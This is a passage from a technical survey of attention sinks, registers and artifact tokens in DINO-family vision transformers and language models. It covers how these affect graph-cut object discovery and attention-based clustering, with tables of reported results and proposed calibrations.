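At 55%, a cut between two groups that are connected only through the registers would have a normalized value of about 0.60, when it should be zero. Splitting off a single token would still give a higher value, but direct links between the groups and uneven links to the registers would worsen the distortion.

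The registers therefore have to be dropped from the graph. If token i gives a share rᵢ of its attention to them, dividing its remaining weights by what is left makes the row sum to one again:

ãᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ / (1 − rᵢ)

A patch that gives 55% of its attention to registers and 3% to another patch would then have an edge to that patch with weight 0.03/0.45, or about 6.7%. A softmax over the same scores without the registers would produce exactly the same weights, so the ratio between any two remaining weights in a row stays the same.

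A patch graph has to leave out both the rows and the columns of the registers in the attention matrix. *REDI* (2026), a method for reducing the number of patch tokens in DINOv3, works with an attention matrix of 201 tokens: the class token, four registers and 196 patches. Keeping only the patches leaves a matrix of 196 by 196. *REDI* scores each patch by the attention it receives from all 201 tokens, which is reasonable for ranking patches. If a patch graph used those scores as degrees, the degrees would still include attention from the registers.

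Dropping the registers may not make the remaining attention a good guide to objects. In the two largest DINOv2 models, *A²* found that the class token's attention to patches located objects less well in the same layers where attention shifted to the registers, so an earlier layer might give a better graph. This evidence is only suggestive, because the class token's attention is a single row of the attention matrix.

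The registers should stay in the network while it runs and be dropped only from the copy of the matrix that becomes the graph. In the small DINOv2 model, Varma and colleagues replaced the registers with average vectors one at a time. Replacing the first lowered the cosine similarity to the original representation by only about 0.01, but replacing a second lowered it by about 0.50, and signals resembling artifact tokens reappeared in the attention maps.

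*Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* found that replacing the registers with their average vectors changed the last layer's attention much less than setting them to zero. It measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. In the small DINOv2 model, the divergence was 0.144 with zeros and 0.005 with averages. For DINOv3, the figures were 0.177 and 0.001.

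One study found severe damage from average vectors and the other found almost none, and the difference in what they measured hardly explains this on its own. In both studies, the network depends on having something in the registers' place. The second study also suggests that this can be nearly the same vector for every image, as in the tests where Fesser and colleagues exchanged broadcast sinks between images.

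## How much of the failure artifact tokens explain

Artifact tokens do not appear to be the main reason that newer vision transformers do badly under graph cuts, because newer models without them also score well below the original DINO. Lin and colleagues tested this in November 2026 by running TokenCut on the final-layer keys of eight models. On VOC07, the original DINO scored 68.5% CorLoc in its small version and 68.7% in its base version. All six DINOv2 and DINOv3 models scored below 48%, including three that have no artifact tokens because they were trained with registers.

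### What registers recover

The table shows how much of the gap trained registers close in DINOv2. The comparison had no large DINO, so the gap for the large model is measured from the base DINO.

| DINOv2 model | No registers | Trained registers | Gain | Share of the gap to DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40.7 | 43.3 | 2.6 | 9% |
| Base | 47.7 | 49.0 | 1.3 | 6% |
| Large | 46.4 | 58.9 | 12.5 | 56% |

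This pattern fits Darcet and colleagues' finding that artifact tokens appeared only in the larger DINOv2 models. The base model's gain is about 65 of the 5,011 images, which could easily be variation between two training runs.

Even the large model's 12.5-point gain from trained registers probably overstates the effect of artifact tokens. Adding a register at test time, which leaves the network's weights unchanged, raised that model's TokenCut score only from 46.4% to 49.2%. With LOST, a test-time register produced about 90% of the gain from trained registers. The results may differ because vector length affects LOST's edges once they include a bias but never affects TokenCut's. If so, most of the 12.5 points come from something else that changes when a model trains with registers.

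DINOv3 is harder still to explain by artifact tokens, since its three versions scored only 39.6% to 42.5% despite training with registers.

The shape of the wrong boxes also points to another cause. An isolated artifact token should produce a very small box. But in 34–58% of VOC07 images, TokenCut with DINOv2 and DINOv3 missed the object and produced a box that ran along two borders and covered at least 40% of the image. These models missed the object in 52–60% of images overall, so such boxes probably make up more than half of each model's errors.

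### Directions that appear on white noise

Lin and colleagues attribute the failure to a few directions in feature space along which patches differ strongly whatever the image shows. They call the effect pareidolia, after the human tendency to see faces in random patterns. To find these directions, they used images of white noise, in which every pixel is independent of the others. Neighboring patches are therefore unrelated, so any smooth pattern in their features must come from the network.

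The test works as follows:

1. Run the model on one noise image of 448 × 448 pixels, collect the final key of every patch, and subtract the average key.
2. Apply a singular value decomposition, which gives perpendicular directions v₁, v₂, … and the variance λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … of the keys along each.
3. For each direction, put every patch's coordinate in its place on the image grid and compute Moran's I, which is close to 1 if neighboring values are similar and close to 0 if they are unrelated.
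4. Starting from v₁, keep directions until one has a Moran's I less than 3/√N above the value expected by chance, where N is the number of patches. On these grids the cutoff is about 0.1.

The base DINOv2 model had 62 such directions out of 768, and the base DINOv3 model had 13. On 500 photographs from VOC07, these directions accounted for 53% of the variance between patches in DINOv2 and 65% in DINOv3, but little of it in the original DINO. In DINOv3, the leading directions form smooth waves across the image.

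The average squared distance between two patches is twice the total variance. If 13 of the 768 directions hold 65% of the variance, they also account for 65% of the average squared distance. The similarity between patches then depends more on the network's fixed pattern than on the objects in the image.

The pattern is strong enough to appear even when TokenCut is run on pure noise. On 50 different noise images, TokenCut returned the same box 46 times with the base DINOv2 model and all 50 times with the base DINOv3 model. With the original DINO, the boxes were scattered.

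### Pareidolic Subspace Calibration

The proposed repair shrinks these directions until they vary no more than the others. It needs no training or labels:

1. Find the s smooth directions with the noise test, once per model.
2. Let m be the median variance of the remaining directions on the noise image. For each smooth direction, compute the factor αⱼ = √(m/λⱼ), limited to values between 0.0001 and 1.
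3. For every real image, replace each key f by

f̃ = f − Σⱼ (1 − αⱼ)(vⱼ·f) vⱼ

4. Run TokenCut on the new keys.

The sum covers only the s smooth directions, so the key's other coordinates stay the same. A direction with 100 times the median variance has a factor of 0.1, so the key's coordinate along it shrinks to a tenth.

| Model | VOC07, original keys | VOC07, calibrated | COCO20K, original keys | COCO20K, calibrated |
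|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, small | 40.7 | 63.4 | 36.4 | 54.3 |
| DINOv2, base | 47.7 | 65.4 | 40.4 | 55.6 |
| DINOv2, large | 46.4 | 65.5 | 38.8 | 57.2 |
| DINOv3, small | 39.6 | 65.4 | 29.0 | 54.2 |
| DINOv3, base | 42.5 | 68.1 | 27.0 | 58.7 |
| DINOv3, large | 39.9 | 63.2 | 27.2 | 54.5 |

On VOC07, calibration closes between 81% and 98% of the gap to DINO. The small and base DINOv2 models gain 22.7 and 17.7 points, although they have no artifact tokens to repair. The share of images with a large box along two borders falls to 3–17%.

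The results also help explain why DINOv2 is good at segmentation with a trained classifier but poor at object discovery. Calibration is an invertible linear map, so a linear classifier can learn to apply or undo it. With a trained linear classifier, the base DINOv3 model scored 51.7% on ADE20K both before and after calibration. TokenCut has no trained part, so it can't learn to give the unhelpful directions less weight.

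The same directions affect attention. Lin and colleagues recomputed the class token's attention with calibrated keys and drew a box around the most attended region, without using a graph. CorLoc on VOC07 rose from 14.4% to 48.8% for the base DINOv2 model and from 24.0% to 49.6% for the base DINOv3 model. Sinks are therefore not the only cause of poor attention maps in these models.

Calibration helps less when TokenCut uses the final output vectors instead of keys. The calibrated outputs of the six models scored between 52.1% and 57.8%, and the small DINOv2 model gained only 1.8 points. Either something else must limit the outputs, or the noise test must fail to detect part of the problem in them.

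### Controls and the injection test

Shrinking almost any strong direction might help, so Lin and colleagues tried several alternatives. The table gives VOC07 scores for the two base models.

| Change to the keys | DINOv2, base | DINOv3, base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 42.5 |
| Shrink the smooth directions | 65.4 | 68.1 |
| Shrink the same number of random directions | 39.9 | 42.6 |
| Remove the same number of leading directions found on photographs | 30.1 | 59.1 |
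| Whitening (equal variance in all directions) | 36.4 | 40.8 |
| Shrink only the first 4 noise directions | 43.2 | 65.2 |
| Shrink the first 64 noise directions | 65.0 | 62.2 |

Removing random directions brought no gain, and in DINOv2 it lowered the score by almost 8 points. Removing the leading directions on photographs, found by ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) as the directions of greatest variance, lowered the score in four of the six models, presumably because those directions also carry information about objects. In the base DINOv3 model, where only 13 directions account for most of the variance, many of the directions found from photographs and from noise are probably the same.

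The exact noise image matters less, since five other white-noise images gave nearly the same scores. Even a plain gray image, for which the test kept over 250 directions, gave 66.1% for DINOv2 and 60.4% for DINOv3.

Lin and colleagues also compared their method with RASA, which removes the directions that best predict a patch's position. RASA raised the six scores by 1.9 to 13.5 points, much less than calibration did. The linearly readable position information that RASA removes is therefore only part of the problem.

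In a reverse experiment, the researchers took the pattern that the base DINOv3 model produces on noise and added it to the keys of the base DINO model in increasing amounts. DINO's score fell as the pattern's share of the variance grew, and it had dropped to DINOv3's score by the time that share was close to its level in DINOv3.

They then shuffled the pattern's values among the patches, which kept its directions and variance but destroyed its smoothness. The damage was just as great when the pattern took up the same share of the variance. Smoothness is therefore useful for finding the directions, but the harm they do depends on how much of the variance they take up.

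The injection shows that excess variance of this kind is enough to cause the failure. It is weaker evidence that these particular directions are special, since equally strong noise along other directions might cause it too. The evidence that the directions are special comes from the calibration and its random-direction control.

### The role of patch-level training

The original DINO learns from an image-level loss, which compares the class token's outputs for different crops of the same image. DINOv2 and DINOv3 add a patch-level loss, in which the model predicts the features of masked patches from the visible ones. The earlier model iBOT added this loss to DINO's training and changed little else.

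To compare models, Lin and colleagues measured how much of the response to noise is the same for every noise image. They centered the keys from eight noise images and averaged them in two groups of four. Their index is the inner product of the two averages divided by the mean squared size of the eight responses. It is 0 if the response depends entirely on the particular noise and 1 if it is always the same.

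In the last layer, models trained with an image-level loss alone scored from 0.08 to 0.24 on the index, and models with a patch-level loss scored from 0.48 to 0.96. Both groups rose to about 0.72 in the early and middle layers, after which the index fell only in the models without a patch-level loss.

Released models differ in many ways, so the team also trained pairs of small models that differed only in the loss. In models trained from scratch on 100 ImageNet categories, adding the patch-level loss lowered CorLoc by 5.6 points but raised classification accuracy from 66.3% to 69.7%. In another pair, both models continued from the released iBOT, and the one that kept the loss scored 8.4 points lower than the one that dropped it.

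These results are the cleanest evidence about the cause, and artifact tokens are unlikely to affect them because the models are small. But the differences are much smaller than the gap of 21 to 29 points between DINO and its successors. Longer training and more data may strengthen the effect, or other changes in DINOv2 and DINOv3 may add to it.

The index also predicts individual scores poorly. MAE has an index of 0.67, about the same as the largest DINOv2 model, yet TokenCut scored 61.5% on MAE in the tests by Wang and colleagues. The index measures whether the response to noise repeats, not how much of the variance in a photograph that response takes up.

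DINOv2 models trained with registers have a lower index at every size, for example 0.56 instead of 0.78 in the large model, so training with registers weakens the fixed pattern as well as removing artifact tokens. That could be why trained registers helped the large model so much more than a test-time register did. It doesn't explain why the small and base models gained so little from a similar drop in the index.

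### Suppressing non-semantic noise

*Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* reached a similar diagnosis earlier in 2026. The study applied PCA to patch vectors from ImageNet and looked for components that respond the same way to photographs and to synthetic noise. For one component and one patch position, let p be the share of photographs with a positive response and q the same share for noise images. The score is the average over all positions of

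2[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] / (√(p² + (1 − p)²) + √(q² + (1 − q)²))

The score equals 1 when every image gives the same sign at each position, and about 0.71 when positive and negative responses are equally common everywhere. Every model with a masked-patch loss had at least two components above 0.75, and the top two separated left from right and top from bottom. Neither DINO nor DeiT-III had any components above 0.75. The proposed method, SOAP, suppresses these components before TokenCut runs.

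The study used TokenCut to segment the most prominent object and scored the result by intersection over union. TokenCut normally treats the side of the cut with the largest eigenvector entry as the object. The study instead chose the side with the strongest response along a component that tends to follow the main object. The table gives results on ECSSD, a benchmark for this task.

| Model | Original features | SOAP, TokenCut's own rule | SOAP, new rule |
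|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, base | 63.9 | 64.1 | 72.6 |
| DINOv3, base | 29.1 | 25.1 | 33.7 |
| iBOT, base | 56.2 | 58.0 | 60.2 |
| CAPI, large | 66.1 | 68.0 | 78.1 |
| MAE, base | 71.1 | 70.7 | 72.1 |

The original DINO scored 74.3% without any correction. For DINOv2, nearly all of the gain came with the new rule. TokenCut had often found a usable boundary but then mistaken the background for the object, so part of the failure may come from choosing the wrong side of the boundary rather than from the graph. Measuring how much SOAP contributes would require scores for the new rule on uncorrected features.

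SOAP's small effect on DINOv2 fits the control above in which shrinking only the first four noise directions also failed to help. SOAP's result on DINOv3 fits the controls less well, since shrinking four directions was nearly enough there. However, SOAP operated on DINOv3's outputs, while the calibration operated on its keys.

### Selecting attention heads

To select attention heads, Object-DINO, from *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers*, computes patch similarities separately from the queries, keys and values of every head in every layer, then averages the three sets for each head. It groups the heads into five clusters based on these averages, keeps the cluster with the most heads from the last layer, and builds TokenCut's graph from the heads in that cluster.

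On VOC07, this raised DINOv3 from 26.0% to 30.8% and DINOv2 from 16.2% to 25.7%. For DINOv3, choosing among the last layer's heads added only 1.5 points, and the rest of the gain came from earlier layers. The improved scores are still below those Lin and colleagues measured with unmodified keys. When they ran Object-DINO themselves, it changed the three DINOv3 scores by −5.0, +6.0 and +0.1 points.

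Their analysis suggests that selecting heads can work when the smooth directions are concentrated in some of the heads. In the last layer of the base DINOv3 model, these directions account for 68–85% of the key energy in five heads and 36–46% in the other seven. Using only the head with the smallest share gave 71.5% on held-out VOC07 images, compared with 67.8% for calibrated keys from all heads. In DINOv2, the directions are spread over every head, and the same choice gave 20.2% and 46.2% in two models, no better than the original keys.

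### A different fault in supervised models

Models trained with class labels also do poorly under graph cuts, but their features vary too sharply from patch to patch. *Spec2R* (Wróbel, Tabor and colleagues, 2026) traces the three strongest directions of the final patch features back through the layers and measures how finely the values along them vary across the image. In DINO, the pattern becomes smoother over the early layers. In DeiT-III, feed-forward steps in the middle layers add fine-grained variation that doesn't follow object boundaries.

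Their remedy retrains only the feed-forward sublayers and the classifier, for about 1,300 training steps. One loss term penalizes any layer that makes the pattern finer, another keeps the orientation of the variation stable, and a third keeps the predictions close to the original model's. ImageNet accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points.

| Base model | TokenCut on VOC07, before | After |
|---|---|---|
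| DeiT-III | 21.2 | 35.7 |
| FlexiViT | 11.1 | 41.0 |
| DeiT-Distilled | 52.6 | 54.4 |

These results are harder to separate from artifact tokens than those on DINOv3. DeiT-III has artifact tokens, and a single patch with an abnormal vector is a very fine-grained variation. Feed-forward steps also create the high norms in the models that Jiang and colleagues studied. The penalty may have removed some artifact tokens. Counting high-norm patches before and after would test this. DeiT-Distilled had a high score from the start, so class labels alone don't cause the fault.

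### Why published scores disagree

The *DINOv3* paper reports much better results for its model than Lin and colleagues do. It gives the 7-billion-parameter version a score of 66.1% on VOC07, ahead of the original DINO. The table shows how much TokenCut scores for the same model families can differ.

| Study | Features | DINO | DINOv2 | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Keys | 68.5–68.7 | 40.7–47.7 | 39.6–42.5 |
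| Lin and colleagues | Outputs | – | 36.8–51.7 | 40.7–48.6 |
| *DINOv3* | Outputs | 60.1–61.1 | 55.6 | 66.1 |
| *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties* | Keys | – | 16.2 | 26.0 |

Scores depend heavily on the protocol. The same base version of the original DINO scored 68.7% in one study, 60.1% in another and 57.4% in the tests by Wróbel and colleagues. Using outputs instead of keys lowers DINO's score by about 8 points but, as the two rows from Lin and colleagues show, often raises DINOv3's. This choice accounts for much of the change in ranking.

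The choice of features can't explain the whole difference, since DINOv3's outputs still scored at most 48.6% in the tests by Lin and colleagues. They tested the small, base and large versions, which have at most 300 million parameters and were trained to imitate the 7-billion-parameter model. That model also had a training stage called Gram anchoring, which the smaller versions did not go through themselves. It keeps the similarities between patches close to those in a cleaner reference model. Both sets of scores could therefore be correct.

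*DINOv3* also used the best similarity threshold for each model. Lin and colleagues selected a threshold on VOC07 too, but their gains from calibration were just as large on VOC12 and COCO20K, where they did not select one.

Several smaller choices add to the differences. Resizing DINOv2's patches from 14 to 16 pixels lowered the base model's score from 47.7% to 44.4%. Siméoni and colleagues note in their survey that some methods draw the box around the largest connected region and others around the region that contains the seed.

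Most studies still find DINOv2 worse than DINO for this task. *DADO* (2025), which combines attention with depth estimates to find objects, went back to the original DINO after tests with DINOv2. The *DINOv3* paper attributes DINOv2's low score partly to artifacts in its features. But the DINOv2 model in that comparison had registers, so these artifacts are unlikely to be the high-norm patches that registers remove.

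### A test that would separate the causes

The large DINOv2 model is the best place to compare the two causes, because it has both. Lin and colleagues have measured three of the four combinations needed:

| DINOv2, large, on VOC07 | Original keys | Calibrated keys |
|---|---|---|
| No register | 46.4 | 65.5 |
| Test-time register | 49.2 | Not measured |

If the two causes act independently, the missing score should be about 68.3%. If it stays near 65.5%, artifact tokens do no further harm once the smooth directions are under control. These two outcomes differ by only about 140 images on VOC07, so the test should include VOC12, which has 11,540 images. It should also cover the largest DINOv2 model, where artifact tokens are clearest. The test should use both keys and outputs, with the same range of thresholds.

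Counting the wrong boxes by type would give a further check. Very small boxes around high-norm patches should become rarer with the register, and large boxes along the borders with calibration. Running TokenCut in the same way on the 7-billion-parameter DINOv3 model, with and without calibration, would show whether the model's good score comes from weaker smooth directions or from the protocol.

Only new training runs could show why trained registers help more than a test-time register. The experiment would need four large models trained on the same data and schedule, one for each combination of registers or no registers and patch-level loss or no patch-level loss.

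## Clustering the attention of language models

A graph of a text usually takes its edges from attention. In such a graph, a sink can be a much stronger hub than an artifact token is in a thresholded patch graph. A causal mask also raises the incoming degree of early tokens, because more tokens can attend to them. The first token's incoming degree is usually higher still because it is a sink.

### Causal masks and degree

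Suppose a model reads five tokens, and each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. The first token puts all its attention on itself, the second puts half on each of the first two, and the fifth puts a fifth on every token. The first column of the attention matrix then sums to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5, or 2.28, and the last column sums to 0.20.

The first token now becomes a sink. Each later token gives it 60% of its attention and spreads the other 40% evenly over the remaining tokens it can attend to, including itself. The table shows the column sums and the degrees after averaging the attention in both directions.

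| Token | Column sum, even attention | Degree | Column sum, with a sink | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.28 | 1.64 | 3.40 | 2.20 |
| 2 | 1.28 | 1.14 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

The two effects are easier to distinguish in longer texts. With even attention over 1,000 tokens, the first column of the attention matrix sums to about 7.5 and the second to about 6.5. If tokens instead give 60% of their attention to the first token, its column sums to about 600. Position gives many early tokens a somewhat higher degree, while a sink gives one token a much higher degree.

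A normalized cut can still separate tokens by position alone. Uniform attention contains no groups, and without a causal mask every split of its graph has a normalized cut value of 1. With the mask, separating the first 100 of 1,000 tokens from the rest has a value of only 0.68, because those 100 tokens can attend only to one another. If two equally common topics alternate throughout the text, the cut between them has a value below 0.68 only when less than about 34% of each token's attention goes to the other topic.

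If two groups of tokens are spread evenly through the text, the causal mask hardly changes the 83% sink share at which separating them becomes worse than splitting off a single token. But the mask makes the sink's influence uneven, because later tokens receive little attention from other tokens. When 60% of each token's attention goes to the sink, the edge to the sink accounts for about 43% of an average token's degree and 60% of the last token's.

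### Random walks on causal attention

Under a causal mask, a random walk that steps from token i to token j with probability aᵢⱼ can only stay in place or move backward. The first token attends only to itself, so a walk that reaches it never leaves. In the five-token example with even attention, a walk from a randomly chosen token has a 46% chance of being at the first token after one step, 67% after two and 81% after three. With the sink, the chances are 68%, 87% and 95%. Both walks eventually end at the first token, so we can't use the long-run distribution to separate a sink from the effect of position.

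Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for stacked attention layers in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*. They multiplied the attention matrices of successive layers and showed that, as layers are added, the first token's share of every token's context approaches 100% exponentially fast. Limiting attention to a window of recent tokens slows this convergence but does not stop it. If all tokens can see the first K tokens, the combined share of those K tokens approaches 100%. The proof leaves out the feed-forward steps and the direct path that carries each token's vector past the attention step.

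In *Attention sinks from the graph perspective*, a 2025 blog post from Gladia Research Group, Francesco Pappone suggests that this bias also helps create sinks. Training signals flow back along the same paths, so they accumulate at early tokens and may teach the model to attend to those tokens even more. He describes the setting as highly simplified.

A causal mask alone isn't enough to produce attention sinks, because Gu's sigmoid models had one but developed no sinks. It isn't necessary either, since vision transformers develop sinks without it.

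Random walks can also reveal groups of tokens, because a walk tends to linger among tokens that attend to one another. *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (Erel, Dünkel and colleagues, 2025) used this to segment images with FLUX, an image generator. A two-step walk that gave more weight to heads whose walks settle slowly classified 84.1% of pixels correctly, compared with 80.6% for a single column of the attention matrix. *ASAP* (2026) instead measures each token's relevance in a vision transformer by its distance from the sink under a random walk.

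These methods don't transfer directly to causal attention. Erel and colleagues use the second-largest eigenvalue of the attention matrix to measure how slowly a walk settles. A causal matrix is triangular, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, which measure only how much each token attends to itself. When a walk could get trapped, they add random jumps between tokens, as Google's PageRank does between web pages. Averaging the attention in both directions also prevents trapping. In the five-token example, the walk on the averaged attention spends 33% of its time at the first token with even attention and 44% with the sink.

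### In-context clustering

Wang, Ren and Wilson (2025), in *In-Context Clustering with Large Language Models*, tested whether the attention among data points in a prompt contains usable groups. They chose random cluster centers with each coordinate between −10 and 10, then drew points around them from a t-distribution, which is close to normal when its degrees of freedom are high and produces many outliers when they are low. Each data set had 10 to 50 points in one to four dimensions and two to five clusters. They listed the points in the prompt as text, rounded to two decimals, and asked the model to give each point a cluster label.

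The researchers also ignored the model's answers and clustered its attention directly:

1. Average the attention matrices of all heads in one layer.
2. Discard the tokens of the system prompt and the instruction.
3. For every pair of data points, average the attention over all pairs of their tokens, which leaves one row and one column per point.
4. Rescale each row to sum to one, then multiply it by its number of nonzero entries.
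5. Symmetrize the matrix and run spectral clustering on it.

Step 4 corrects for the mask. If a point attends equally to itself and all earlier points, every nonzero entry in its row becomes 1, wherever the point is in the list. The step would not remove a sink. In the five-token example, the fifth token's weight would be 3.0 for the sink and 0.5 for each of the other four tokens.

With Llama 3.1 8B, spectral clustering on the best layer averaged 85% accuracy, compared with 74% for the model's own answers. The table shows the results for two clusters, averaged over seven values of the degrees of freedom. Fine-tuning used about 100,000 generated clustering problems.

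| Model and dimensions | Own answers (%) | Attention, best layer (%) | Attention, layer 23 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1 | 72 | 73 | 73 |
| Original, 2 | 71 | 80 | 77 |
| Original, 3 | 67 | 81 | 75 |
| Fine-tuned, 1 | 89 | 74 | 72 |
| Fine-tuned, 2 | 95 | 87 | 83 |
| Fine-tuned, 3 | 98 | 93 | 90 |

Most middle layers showed clear blocks of attention within the clusters, and most heads had similar patterns. In the last layer, vertical and diagonal lines usually replaced the blocks. Choosing the best layer requires the true labels, so the results for the fixed layer 23 are a fairer estimate. At that layer, clustering the original model's attention was still more accurate than using its answers in two and three dimensions, but after fine-tuning the answers were more accurate.

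The attention graph was not an especially good way to cluster these numbers. For two clusters in three dimensions, k-means on the numbers themselves was 75% accurate with the most outliers and 99% accurate with the fewest, compared with 77% and 88% for the best layer of the original model.

The accuracies also need a baseline that accounts for the random cluster sizes. If the larger cluster holds 75% of the points, a useless cut that splits off a single point is about 75% accurate. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show how often the clustering had the kind of failure a strong hub would cause.

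Wang, Ren and Wilson discarded the prompt in step 2 to focus on the data. This also removed the main sink, the beginning-of-text token, which is part of the prompt. They averaged the heads before this step, which reduced the influence of heads with strong sinks. A head that gives 90% of its attention to the prompt contributes a tenth as much weight as a head that attends only to the data.

Weaker sinks could remain among the data. For instance, Ruscio and colleagues found heads in Qwen2.5 7B that specialize in commas. But such sinks would probably not favor one point much over another, because every point in a data set has the same number of coordinates and so about the same number of commas.

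### Attention graphs that keep the sink

No study appears to have partitioned a language model's attention graph with and without the sink and compared the results. Repeating the in-context clustering with the first token kept as a node would provide this comparison.

The closest evidence comes from measurements of graph shape. Ruscio and colleagues built attention graphs from 500 Wikipedia sentences of 6 to 50 tokens, keeping only the edges above a threshold. They measured how closely each graph resembled a star, in which every token links only to the center. Llama 3.2 3B's graphs scored 0.93 to 0.97 in the early, middle and late layers with a threshold of 0.1, but about 0.54 with a threshold of 0.001, which keeps many weaker edges.

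A high threshold can remove most of the edges that reflect content and leave mainly those to the sink. The graph then resembles a star, and a perfect star has no groups to find. The researchers also removed sinks from the attention matrices, but only to measure how much the distribution of attention changed.

Other studies measure how well connected the tokens are using the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph Laplacian, called the Fiedler value. *Spectral Archaeology* (Noël, 2026) compared active and passive sentences in 12 language models. In Phi-3-mini, the Fiedler value at layer 2 was about 0.90 for active English sentences and 0.14 for passive ones. *Geometry of Reason* (2026) applies similar graphs to mathematical reasoning, and *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations* (2026) applies them to number sequences. None of these studies uses the corresponding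 eigenvector to divide the tokens into groups.

A sink can raise the Fiedler value by itself. If two groups connect only through a sink with share s, the second eigenvalue of the normalized Laplacian is s/(2 − s). At a share of 80% it is 0.67, although the groups give each other no attention. A drop in the value could therefore mean that the text has separated into groups, or only that its tokens attend less to the first token. Noël's graphs include every token, so the value alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

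### SLASH

Weakening a sink while the model runs could also help the model itself use the attention among ordinary tokens. In *SLASH the Sink*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this on graphs written as text. A prompt might list the edges as (0,1) (0,3) (2,3) and ask whether the graph contains a cycle. In some middle-layer heads, tokens mostly attended to other tokens describing edges from the same source node, which produced a sawtooth pattern in the attention matrix. The model had partly rebuilt the graph's structure, but the sink received much of the attention in these heads.

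If every token gives a share λ of its attention to the sink, its attention output is approximately

hᵢ = λv₁ + (1 − λ)gᵢ

where v₁ is the sink's value vector and gᵢ is the average value vector of the token's neighbors in the graph. The sink adds the same vector to every token, so it cancels when two outputs are subtracted. The distance between them is 1 − λ times what it would be without the sink. At λ = 0.8, only a fifth of the original distance remains.

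SLASH multiplies the attention to the first token by a factor γ between 0 and 1 and redistributes the rest:

a′ᵢ₁ = γaᵢ₁

a′ᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ(1 − γaᵢ₁)/(1 − aᵢ₁) for every other token j

With a sink share of 0.8 and γ = 0.5, the sink's share falls to 0.4 and every other weight triples. The ratios among the other weights stay the same. The method chooses where and how strongly to intervene as follows:

1. Keep the heads with complex attention patterns, measured by the entropy of their singular values.
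2. Compare the strongest weights in each remaining head with the true structure of sample graphs. Score the head by the share of the true pattern it covers, multiplied by the share of the area outside the pattern that it leaves empty.
3. Select the heads above automatic thresholds for both measures, and apply the reweighting to every head in their layers.
4. Try several values of γ on a small separate set of problems and keep the best one for each model and task.

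The model's weights don't change. The table gives average accuracy on nine graph tasks, including finding cycles, testing connectivity and finding shortest paths.

| Model | Without SLASH (%) | With SLASH (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.5 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2 | 35.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 15.1 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.4 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 20.2 | 29.8 |

SLASH changed the scores of three models already fine-tuned for graph problems by half a point or less. Liu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had already strengthened these models' attention to graph structure. SLASH was less reliable when the task depended mainly on word meaning. On a sentiment task with syntax trees, it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 63.8% to 58.3% but raised Qwen3 8B's from 51.3% to 61.3%.

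One control fits the explanation poorly. If the sink hides graph structure in particular heads, reweighting only those heads should help. In Qwen3 8B, doing so lowered accuracy on cycles from 39.5% to 14.3%, while reweighting every head in the same layers raised it to 90.5%. Liu and colleagues argue that heads in a layer work together and that changing only some of them disrupts their coordination. Much of the gain could also come from something other than clearer graph structure.

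Results on molecules raise a similar doubt, because SLASH may have improved how some models respond as well as how they read a graph. Qwen3 8B answered only 0.3% of yes-or-no questions about HIV inhibition correctly without SLASH and 67.0% with it. A score near zero on such questions suggests that the model often failed to give a valid answer. Several other models scored exactly 93.2% on this task both with and without SLASH, as they would if they always gave the same answer.

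These experiments support the idea that attention among ordinary tokens contains structure. But they measure answer accuracy and don't partition the attention graph, so they can't show how much a sink damages a partition.

### Sinks as spectral spikes

A sink also leaves a simple mark on the attention matrix. If every token gives the first token the same share s, the matrix is

A = s·1e₁ᵀ + (1 − s)B

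where 1 is a column of ones, e₁ᵀ is a row with a 1 for the first token and zeros elsewhere, and B contains the rest of the attention, rescaled so that each row sums to one. The first part has rank one because all its rows are identical. Real sink shares vary between tokens, so the sink's contribution is only nearly rank one.

Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, followed this pattern into the output of the attention step, Y = AV. They studied the covariance between tokens, YYᵀ/d, where d is the number of dimensions. If the value vectors behave like random noise, the expected covariance is proportional to

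AAᵀ = Σⱼ aⱼaⱼᵀ

where aⱼ is column j of the attention matrix. Every column adds a rank-one term with an eigenvalue equal to its squared length. If each of 512 tokens gives the first one 46.7% of its attention, the first column has a squared length of about 112. With the remaining attention spread evenly, every other column has a squared length below 0.5.

Random matrix theory limits how large an eigenvalue is likely to be by chance. For noise of variance σ², n tokens and d dimensions, the eigenvalues of the covariance lie below about σ²(1 + √(n/d))². A strong sink produces an eigenvalue above this limit, called a spike. The spike's eigenvector follows the sink's column, so it mainly reflects how much attention each token gives to the sink.

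Kim and colleagues used this description to study gated attention, here with a separate gate value for each entry of a head's output. The gate depends on the token, so it can shrink the sink's contribution more at some positions than at others. They proved that the energy of the spike after the gate is

a² Σᵢ sᵢ²‖Γᵢu‖²

where a² is its original energy, s is its unit direction across tokens, u is its unit direction across features and Γᵢ is the diagonal matrix of gate values at token i. If the gate lowers this energy enough, the spike disappears among the eigenvalues expected from noise.

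In a gated Qwen model with about 1 billion parameters, the largest eigenvalues moved closer to the noise limit and the leading eigenvector matched the sink columns less closely. Before the features were standardized, the gate removed about 95% of the energy both from directions closely aligned with the sink and from other directions. After standardization, the sink-aligned directions kept 74.0% of their covariance, compared with 94.5% for the others. Most of the shrinkage was therefore general, with a smaller effect specific to the sink.

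The gate acts after the attention weights, so switching it on or off in one layer leaves that layer's attention graph unchanged. The gate weakens the hub by changing what the model learns. Kim and colleagues trained versions of Pythia 410M with and without the gate, and average attention to the first token was 1.3% with it and 8.4% without it. They also cite earlier work in which gating reduced this average from 46.7% to 4.8%.

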